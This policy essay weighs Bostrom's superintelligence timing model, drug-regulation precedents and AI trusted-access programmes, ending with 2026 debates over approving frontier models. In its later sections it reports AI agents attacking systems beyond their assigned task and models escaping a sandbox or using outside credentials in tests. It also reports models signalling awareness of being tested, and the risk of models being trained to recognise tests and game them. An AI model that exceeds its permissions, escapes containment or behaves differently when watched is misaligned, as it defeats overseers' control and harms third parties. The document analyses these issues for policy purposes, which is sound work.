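An earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, makes the difference easy to calculate. Binder assumed that superintelligence either secures humanity's future or destroys it, and that until then humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered viruses. The goal is to maximise the chance of a secure future. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a proportion equal to the yearly risk from other causes. If safety work cuts the danger from superintelligence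 by 10 per cent a year and the other risk is 0.1 per cent a year, launch should wait until that danger has fallen to about 1 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, the wait is about 38 years.

Bostrom's rule has almost the same form, but it uses the rate at which individuals die, 2.5 per cent a year, instead of the rate at which humanity might die out. This raises the risk at launch from 1 to 19 per cent. People who want humanity to survive and people who want to survive themselves can therefore agree on every fact and still choose launch dates almost three decades apart. Both rules favour launching eventually, Binder's because a constant extinction risk, however small, would end humanity sooner or later.

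Giving future generations some weight, even if less than our own, can change Bostrom's answer. One LessWrong reader tested the model by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk started at 50 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year, they would wait about 20 years instead of nine. Their life expectancy would fall from about 910 to 820 years, and the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent.

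Another reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could equally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies would then be equivalent to a certainty that 97 per cent of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, and the reader argued that the first is worse still because the survivors of the second could have descendants. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results were the same. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances, but neither point addresses the claim about descendants.

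Other critics said the same reasoning implies that any earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. One posed a simpler case in which everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. A calculation based only on existing people's welfare would show almost no loss, yet governments would surely treat universal infertility as a catastrophe.

Bostrom answered that he wasn't defending the person-affecting perspective as correct. He said it might be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, since they spend much more on today's population than on preventing climate change. That is true, but his model doesn't count future people at all, which is very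 different from caring less about them. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that the best date all things considered also depends on other important factors.

Häggström calls this kind of qualification a "deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will take the conclusion literally, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. The paper gives policymakers some reason to take it literally, because it states without qualification that surgery for a fatal condition is the appropriate comparison. That is true only if nobody but the patient has a stake in her survival.

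### The patient's consent

Even when an operation's expected gain in life-years is positive, the surgeon explains the risks and the patient decides. Häggström points out that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, an omission he finds "shockingly elitist". The comparison with surgery therefore leaves out the feature that makes risky surgery acceptable.

Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences the model assumes. He guesses that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question as absurd, and that very few would answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. Nobody can be sure without a survey, but evidence from medicine suggests that he is closer to the truth than the break-even formula. Even risk-tolerant respondents in the FDA's obesity study wanted a large and lasting weight loss in return for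 a 0.01 per cent risk of death. Researchers could test Bostrom's gamble in the same kind of discrete-choice survey, although respondents may struggle to imagine 1,400 years of healthy life.

Many people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out. They may want their children to grow up in a world they recognise, or humanity to continue after them. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people who would launch early care about their grandchildren, while young people who would wait care about their parents. This argument works only for relatives who are already alive.

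When LessWrong readers objected that consent was missing, he replied that a doctor can set out the trade-offs before a patient decides, and that an analysis of AI can set them out too, whoever ends up deciding. He expects the decision to emerge from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the practical question is how people might nudge them. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means nobody can treat the result as authorisation to proceed.

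The paper explicitly does not advocate any particular policy, and it lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing deployment only once a system met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but he expects regulators would struggle to define the standards precisely enough.

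Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Such a vote would give a launch far more legitimacy than a decision by one company or government, but it would still differ from a patient's consent. If 60 per cent of the world's eight billion people agreed to a launch, about three billion people who hadn't agreed would also be exposed to its risks.

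## Giving dangerous capabilities only to those who need them

An AI company can give some customers a dangerous capability and withhold it from the rest, much as drug regulators have long restricted access to certain medicines. If developers could do this reliably, a regulator could accept the risks of an urgent use without accepting them for every trivial one. Superintelligence is an exception, because nobody could launch it only for the people willing to risk it.

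### How thalidomide came back

Drug companies sold thalidomide as a sedative in dozens of countries from 1957 until the early 1960s, when doctors traced a wave of birth defects to it. It injured more than 10,000 children, many born with missing or shortened limbs. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave some to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep and found that it healed a complication called erythema nodosum leprosum, in which an immune reaction causes painful lumps, fever and nerve damage. By the 1990s Americans with AIDS were buying thalidomide on the black market to treat mouth ulcers and severe weight loss, and nobody was checking whether the buyers were pregnant.

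The FDA approved thalidomide for the leprosy complication in July 1998, on condition that its manufacturer, Celgene, restrict distribution. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. A woman who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take a pregnancy test in the day before her first dose, every week for the first month and regularly after that. Men had to use condoms. Pharmacists checked each patient's registration and supplied no more than 28 days' worth of capsules per prescription, with no refills.

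Uhl and colleagues reported in *Drug Safety* in 2006 on about 124,000 registered patients. Some 6,000 were women who could become pregnant, and the programme had recorded only a handful of pregnancies. In Brazil, where leprosy is much more common and controls on thalidomide were looser, doctors reported three children with thalidomide injuries in the mid-2000s.

Preventing pregnancies was easier in the American programme than these figures suggest, because about 95 per cent of its patients couldn't become pregnant. In 2006 the FDA required a similar programme for isotretinoin, an acne drug that also causes birth defects and that many young women take. That programme recorded more than 100 pregnancies in its first year.

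Thalidomide's registration programme didn't confine the drug to leprosy patients. Most people who took it had cancer, mainly multiple myeloma, which the FDA didn't add to the label until 2006. The programme controlled the danger to fetuses and left each doctor to judge whether a patient was ill enough to need the drug.

Expanded access, the FDA's route for giving unapproved drugs to patients outside clinical trials, selects patients by need. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative treatment. The FDA must find that the potential benefit justifies the risk and that supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials needed for approval. For a single patient, the doctor must also judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. An ethics board reviews the plan, the patient consents, and the FDA requires more evidence as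 the number of patients grows. The company can refuse to supply the drug. If it agrees, it may charge a single patient no more than its direct costs, so it has little to gain from exaggerating the need.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

AI developers have themselves begun to restrict capabilities, mostly in cybersecurity, where a model that finds security holes in software helps both the software's owner to repair them and an attacker to exploit them. Under this practice, called trusted access, developers give vetted users capabilities that they leave out of the public version.

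Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it to only about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the company had privately warned senior officials that the model made large cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the first places went mainly to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

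A week later Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with filters that blocked risky requests about hacking and biology. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release. During the summer the US government used an export-control directive to suspend access to both models, and later allowed Anthropic to restore access.

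Anthropic has kept this pairing in each release since. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters flag a request, a less capable model usually answers, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1's did. If protection is just as strong, as Anthropic says, the earlier filters turned away many harmless requests.

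Pairing Fable with Mythos partly solves the problem of approving one model for many uses. The two resemble a single molecule sold under two labels, with a mild version for everyone and a strong version for registered users. But Fable's filters sort requests by subject and danger, not by how badly anyone needs the answer.

### What applicants must prove

Security workers whose requests Fable blocks can apply for more access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three tiers as of early December 2026.

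| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | What Anthropic unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business registration, a description of their security work, secure sign-in | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also a professional record in security testing, background checks on staff and tighter control of devices | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them |
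| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of work that they can't do with Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |

An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations mostly vouch for their own security controls. For professional standing, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry of accredited testers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no deadline.

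Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that uses the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, among other things. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse, and staff review the conversations that its software flags. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the model without this storage.

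OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels introduced in August 2026. Daybreak Blue relaxes the refusals of several general models for verified defenders, and Daybreak Red covers test attacks and gives access to specialised cyber models. Defenders had complained that ordinary models refused too much of their work, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026).

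OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, after rating its hacking ability Critical, the highest level in the company's safety framework. The public could use Astra only with its cyber safeguards in place. In late November, OpenAI still relaxed those safeguards for Daybreak Red users but not for Daybreak Blue users, and it applied the same rule to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red. Even for Blue, they must be adults on a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key.

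OpenAI requires yet another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra launched on 5 November and trained to find and exploit security holes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rates this model Critical and monitors it for actions the user has not authorised. OpenAI thus makes more dangerous capabilities harder to get, as the FDA did when it set stricter terms for fast-acting fentanyl than for other opioids.

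### Whether access follows need

Project Glasswing comes closest to the severity rule. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of the June group, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This resembles judging how serious an illness is, though the people who would suffer are mostly the organisations' customers. Specialized Access also partly reflects unmet need, because applicants must explain what they can't do with the lower tier.

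Anthropic also has some evidence of benefit. It says that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The number of flaws found is a surrogate endpoint, because finding a flaw protects no one until someone repairs it, and Anthropic says that people now struggle to confirm and repair flaws as quickly as the models find them.

Otherwise, the programmes choose applicants for their trustworthiness and usefulness to cyber defence. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists doubts about an applicant's identity among its reasons for refusal, along with the danger that someone might divert the capability or force the applicant to share it. Anthropic also says it will be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence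 agencies or police.

These criteria can favor applicants who need access less. A rural hospital with old computers and no security staff may be in far more danger than a bank with a team of certified testers, but the bank will find it much easier to qualify. Anthropic has a good reason for asking about security, since a thief could take over the hospital's account more easily. The hospital's weak security raises both its need for access and the risk of granting it, as severe depression does for the chatbot user.

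Developers can partly solve this problem by giving customers a model's results but not the model. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't instruct the model directly, and a person must approve each repair. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access. Similarly, OpenAI lets approved security firms use its restricted models on behalf of clients, who never get the models. A clinic controls a drug in much the same way when it gives a patient an infusion instead of sending her home with the vial. The hospital could get this kind of help without passing every test itself, if it could pay. Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits for securing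 open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* aims to exclude people "without a legitimate scientific need". "Need" here means only a credible reason to do the work, so a team looking for a cure for a fatal childhood disease and a team improving a hay fever tablet could both qualify on the same terms.

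Vetting also protects less as a programme grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 intends harm and that vetting turns away 95 per cent of them. The chance that at least one approved user is dangerous is then about 0.1 per cent with 200 users and about 78 per cent with 300,000. Nobody knows the real rates, but the pattern is the same as with isotretinoin, whose programme had to prevent pregnancies among many more women than thalidomide's did. Once a programme is that large, the developer depends mostly on its filters and monitoring.

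### Prescriber, pharmacist and regulator in one company

Thalidomide's safeguards relied on people with different interests. The doctor diagnosed the illness, judged whether the patient needed the drug, and earned nothing from its sale. The pharmacist could refuse to dispense it. Celgene ran the registry and profited from the sales, but the FDA set the conditions and could enforce them.

With trusted access, the developer does nearly all of this. It writes the criteria, judges the applicants, runs the filters, reads the flagged conversations and sells the product. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies, and OpenAI's biology terms give it similar freedom. Someone whom Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic judges that application too, whereas a patient whose doctor refuses to prescribe a drug can ask another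 doctor.

A developer earns more by approving more customers, so it might approve too many. But a scandal over misuse could cost it far more than one subscription brings in, so it might instead refuse too many small or unfamiliar applicants. Its decisions can also affect competition between its customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that access to the best models had itself become an advantage in the security business.

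Anthropic also competes in that business. Any of its Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. An outside company needs approval to build a product on the model, and as of early December it couldn't apply if its customers would be able to give the model instructions. The rule makes sense as a safety measure, since people misuse a model through the instructions they give it. But it also protects Anthropic's product, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced Anthropic.

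Safety restrictions on drugs have raised the same problem. In 2014 the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, alleging that it had used thalidomide's safety programme as an excuse not to sell Mylan the samples it needed to develop a cheaper copy. Celgene denied wrongdoing and later settled. In 2019 Congress passed a law that lets generic companies sue for samples. The lawsuit and the law were possible because courts and legislators could examine the FDA's published restrictions.

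The US government has some of a regulator's power over Mythos. It helps to review applicants for the highest tier, and when it used export controls to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it showed that someone besides the developer could halt access. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and they don't involve weighing benefits against risks. When the government relented, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, according to the announcements collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign hospital could have needed it more than any of them.

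### Where restricted access fails

Celgene was the only legal supplier of thalidomide in the United States, so controlling its capsules meant controlling nearly all the supply. An AI developer, however, controls only its own model. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing their restrictions.

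Openly released models have generally been months behind the best restricted ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at about three months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to eight months. Both estimates were for general ability, so the lag in hacking ability may differ.

Trusted access gives defenders a head start, but this helps only if they use it to repair their software. Once the head start ends, the restrictions mainly limit people who follow the rules. Some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their complaint supports looser rules for defenders,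 but it doesn't show that the original restriction was a mistake, because an attacker who must wait six months for an open model could do more harm if the developer gave him a better one today.

A developer loses control even sooner if its model is stolen. Halting shipments was enough to withdraw natalizumab, but a thief could run a stolen model on other computers and copy it without limit, and the developer couldn't stop this by closing an account. A rival can also train its own model on a restricted model's answers, a practice called distillation, and may gain some of the restricted model's capability without obtaining the model itself.

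Vetting customers also fails if the AI system exceeds its permissions. An honest, well-qualified customer can set a safe task for a model that then attacks something outside that task, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face in July. In this respect an AI agent is more like a transplanted pig kidney than thalidomide, because the kidney's recipient could spread a virus despite following every instruction.

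Developers have been trying to make the models themselves more reliable. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside it in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that they might be undergoing a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

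OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as better at staying within the limits that researchers set. In tests that offered it a forbidden target, it left the target alone 99.93 per cent of the time without special safety instructions, and every time with them. At the first rate, it would exceed its permission in about 70 of every 100,000 equally tempting tasks from customers. Most real tasks are less tempting, so the true rate is probably lower. That rate depends on the model and the environment it runs in, and hardly at all on how carefully OpenAI chose the customers.

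## A sliding scale or a fixed ceiling, and who decides

Vetting customers can't remove a danger that comes from the model itself, so someone has to decide how much of that danger to allow. One approach extends the severity rule to AI and lets a greater benefit justify a greater risk. Another sets a ceiling on risk that no benefit can raise. Drug regulators have no general ceiling on the risk to a patient, since someone who is dying may reasonably accept almost any risk. They come closer to one when a drug could harm people other than the patient, as the FDA does with new animal antibiotics.

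### How the two rules differ

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examine how AI companies and regulators could set explicit risk limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Companies already accept some risk without stating it. Releasing a model might, for example, mean accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that someone uses it to acquire a biological weapon. In their framework, whoever sets the threshold can make it less strict when the benefits are greater.

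The argument for counting benefits is the same as in drug law. Refusing a useful product harms the people it would have helped, and a regulator who looks only at risk ignores that harm. A ceiling is also hard to choose without considering benefits, because nobody would tolerate any risk from a nuclear plant that produced no electricity. Koessler and colleagues argue that a regulator should always count benefits when defining a limit, even if it no longer counts them when applying the limit to a particular case.

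Supporters of a ceiling worry that a company that has spent heavily on a model will be inclined to judge its risk acceptable, and a limit fixed in advance makes that harder. A sliding scale also lets developers justify more risk by promising larger benefits, as Bostrom's 97 per cent break-even risk shows. Koessler and colleagues add that the margin of safety should be larger when the harm is more serious and less reversible.

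British nuclear regulation combines a fixed ceiling with a sliding scale. Regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues cite general guidance from Britain's safety regulator that excludes benefits from consideration above the upper limit, so benefits can help to justify a risk only below it.

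The table compares the rules using three invented products. Each could cause a disaster that kills a million outsiders, who would lose 40 million life-years in total. The ceiling on the probability of such a disaster is 1 in 100,000.

| Product | Benefit (life-years) | Probability of disaster | Expected loss (life-years) | Sliding scale | Ceiling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, low risk | 100 | 1 in a million | 40 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
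| Trivial, low risk | 10 | 1 in a million | 40 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Very useful, higher risk | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

The dispute is about the last product. Refusing it gives up an expected 96,000 life-years, which is a lot to lose for a ceiling set at a round number. But the probability of disaster is only an estimate, and the product does more harm than good if the true probability is more than 25 times higher. An error of that size would be remarkable for a drug tested on thousands of patients. Informed people's estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ by far more than that, so I would expect many products that passed a sliding scale to be mistakes. The ceiling guards against those mistakes, but it also rules out some good products.

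Using both rules still leaves open where to put the ceiling. Koessler and colleagues found three main methods for setting limits in other industries: looking at the risks people accept in daily life, copying another industry's limits, and comparing costs with benefits. Copying is the most common, but limits vary by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

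Some regulators also tighten the limit faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents becomes 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. It allows a ten-death accident once in 100,000 years and a 1,000-death accident once in a billion years. If a regulator applied the same rule to an AI disaster that killed ten million people, the limit would be 1 in 100 quadrillion a year. No test could show that a model met that limit, so the regulator would have to ban the model or ignore the rule.

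Few regulators have tried the third method. Shipping regulators did, borrowing aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths and using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue misses benefits such as scientific advances. Measuring by revenue would also rank a product that sells well for trivial purposes above one that saves the lives of people who can't pay.

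Since nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many people it might kill. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk a company accepts unless someone also estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk instead of stating the likelihood and severity of harm directly.

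### What the developers and the EU have written

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could choose the thresholds themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is a ceiling, though an unquantified one. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". The policy still lists capability thresholds, including the ability to help a well-resourced team develop a new weapon that could do as much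 damage as COVID-19. But its recommendations for keeping such risks low are now aims for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic has thus moved from a ceiling towards a sliding scale. It says the relevant benefits are those to the world, but it doesn't commit to measuring them or showing who receives them. A drug company that claims its product's benefits justify the risks has to support that claim with trials.

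The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a model reaches High capability in an area such as hacking or biology, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The test doesn't include the model's benefits, so it resembles a fixed ceiling, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

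Under its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta stops developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophic scenarios involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. If the model would only make such a scenario significantly easier, Meta holds it back until it has reduced the risk. A model that clears these tests can go ahead, and Meta says it considers benefits as well as risks in its decisions. This comes close to the British combination of a ceiling and a benefit test. The ceiling is high, however, because "uniquely" excludes scenarios that criminals could already carry out in some other way.

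The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks each company to define and justify risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities. The company must allow a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The code prescribes neither a number nor a method for weighing benefits. Meta declined to sign it.

| Document | Do benefits count? | Whose benefits? | Who judges? |
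|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Yes, in a general judgment | The world's | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Not in the test for safeguards | None | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by the board |
| Meta's framework (February 2025) | Yes, below the thresholds | Society's | Company leaders |
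| EU code (July 2025) | No stated role | None | The company first, then the Commission as enforcer |

Only the EU code involves a public authority, which checks criteria the company has already written. Anthropic shares its Risk Reports with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information an independent expert would consider important. The trust can also ask for an outside review. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release.

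Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set these limits, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The same applies to judging benefits, because a company that weighs its customers' gains against other people's risks relies on its own estimates of both.

### When a rival has already released a similar model

A company can argue that its model adds little danger because rivals offer models that are just as dangerous. This argument relies on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a product and the risk without it. Koessler and colleagues consider marginal risk the right measure for dangers that exist anyway, such as cyberattacks, if companies express it as an absolute number. They point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

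Whether a rival's release lowers the added risk depends on how the harm happens. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and a terrorist group needs only one of them. If any one is available, the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year. Once four companies have released their models, the fifth release adds no risk. But every company can make this argument about the other four, and together they have still created the whole 1 per cent. The argument also depends on timing. If a rival won't release its model for another three months, going first adds about 0.25 percentage points to that year's risk.

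Now suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, and that each of the five companies' models has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 3.94 per cent with four models and 4.90 per cent with five, so the fifth company adds 0.96 points, almost as much as if it had no rivals. A competitor's recklessness is therefore hardly an excuse for releasing an agent that might break into other people's computers.

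Companies also choose baselines inconsistently, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and some compare their models with human performance. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models, or the systems its rivals are expected to release. They warn that including rivals' expected systems might lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

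Anthropic gives the best argument on the other side. It says that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, and it is a reason to consider competitors when judging a company. Under Anthropic's policy, both its board and its trust must approve if the company relies heavily on marginal risk while industry-wide risk is high. Anthropic must also describe its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If it had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a highly capable model, it would delay until it could make a strong case for safety.

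OpenAI's framework includes a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after confirming that the risk has changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. The LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a defence of such "escape clauses" in early voluntary commitments, on the ground that responsible companies might otherwise keep their promises while irresponsible ones rush ahead. But a company is most likely to use the clause during a race, when the promise matters most.

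A drug company can't win approval for a dangerous painkiller by arguing that a rival's unapproved one has already raised the death rate. The FDA would act against the rival instead. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that drug companies had little reason to pay for safety tests until the law required them of everyone. Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should ideally judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. A risk ceiling for the whole industry would stop companies from using one another as an excuse, though a foreign developer could still ignore it.

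### The argument over drug-style approval in 2026

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation at the start of 2026, but Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public changed the discussion. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a New York Times report of 4 May that the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group on vetting new models. One option was a review by the National Security Agency and other security officials, but it wouldn't necessarily have let them block a release. On 5 May the government's AI testing centre announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

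Hatheway objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that a working group that included the companies under review wouldn't be independent. She wanted universities and nonprofit institutes to have the money and computing power to test models themselves. Her complaint also applies to the severity rule. Security officials could judge whether a model helps hackers but are badly placed to judge how much it helps someone with a serious illness.

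Daniel Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, opposed approval altogether. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argued that a drug's chemical properties are fixed and its risks can be measured, while a language model can respond in countless ways to countless requests, so a certificate of safety would give false reassurance. Like Chilson, he thought that approval would favour large companies over small ones. Anthropic had dealt with Mythos without any government order, and he expected reputation, commercial interest and lawsuits to keep companies careful.

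Lyons is right that the risks of a general model are harder to bound. But if nobody can measure them, nobody can know that the benefits exceed them, and it isn't obvious that uncertainty should favour release. Drug risks also look more measurable in hindsight than they did at the time, as natalizumab's first approval showed. Lyons's example of Mythos depends on one company's decision. Hatheway drew the opposite lesson from it, that a safety system shouldn't depend on who is chief executive.

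On 21 May Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight. The following week Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued against judging models by what they can do. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) compares AI systems to people, whom governments regulate mainly by punishing harmful acts. Stoica says no regulator could anticipate every task a model might receive, or test it with tools that didn't exist when it was approved. He wants basic testing before release, followed by continuous independent checks on how systems behave, with stricter duties for more autonomous and widely used ones. He is also executive chairman of the AI companies Databricks and Anyscale, and of Arena, which ranks models, so he has a commercial interest in the rules.

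His proposal resembles the monitoring that drug regulators do after approval, and it would catch problems that laboratory tests miss. The comparison with people is weaker for the worst harms. Punishment requires that somebody survives to impose it and that the offender can pay or go to prison. Governments also don't rely on punishment where one mistake could kill thousands, so they license nuclear operators before they start a reactor.

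The idea of approval returned in July, when Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes a passage in which companies would at first voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Marcus, who in 2023 had asked the Senate for testing before release, welcomed the plan but insisted on independent experts. He had suggested following the FDA's comparison of costs and benefits.

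Thirty days is long enough to test whether a model can write a dangerous virus's genetic code but far too short to learn whether it makes its users better off, so the Hassabis plan is easier to combine with a ceiling on dangerous abilities than with a severity rule. A reader of Marcus's post warned that if companies knew the tests beforehand, they could train models to recognise them and behave well, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do. Secret tests would avoid this, but companies and the public would find it harder to challenge the results.

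On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a safety committee on each board. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and it gives no regulator the power to refuse a model. The companies therefore still decide whether their own models are safe enough to release. Drug companies lost that power in 1938, when Congress first required them to submit evidence of safety before selling a new medicine.

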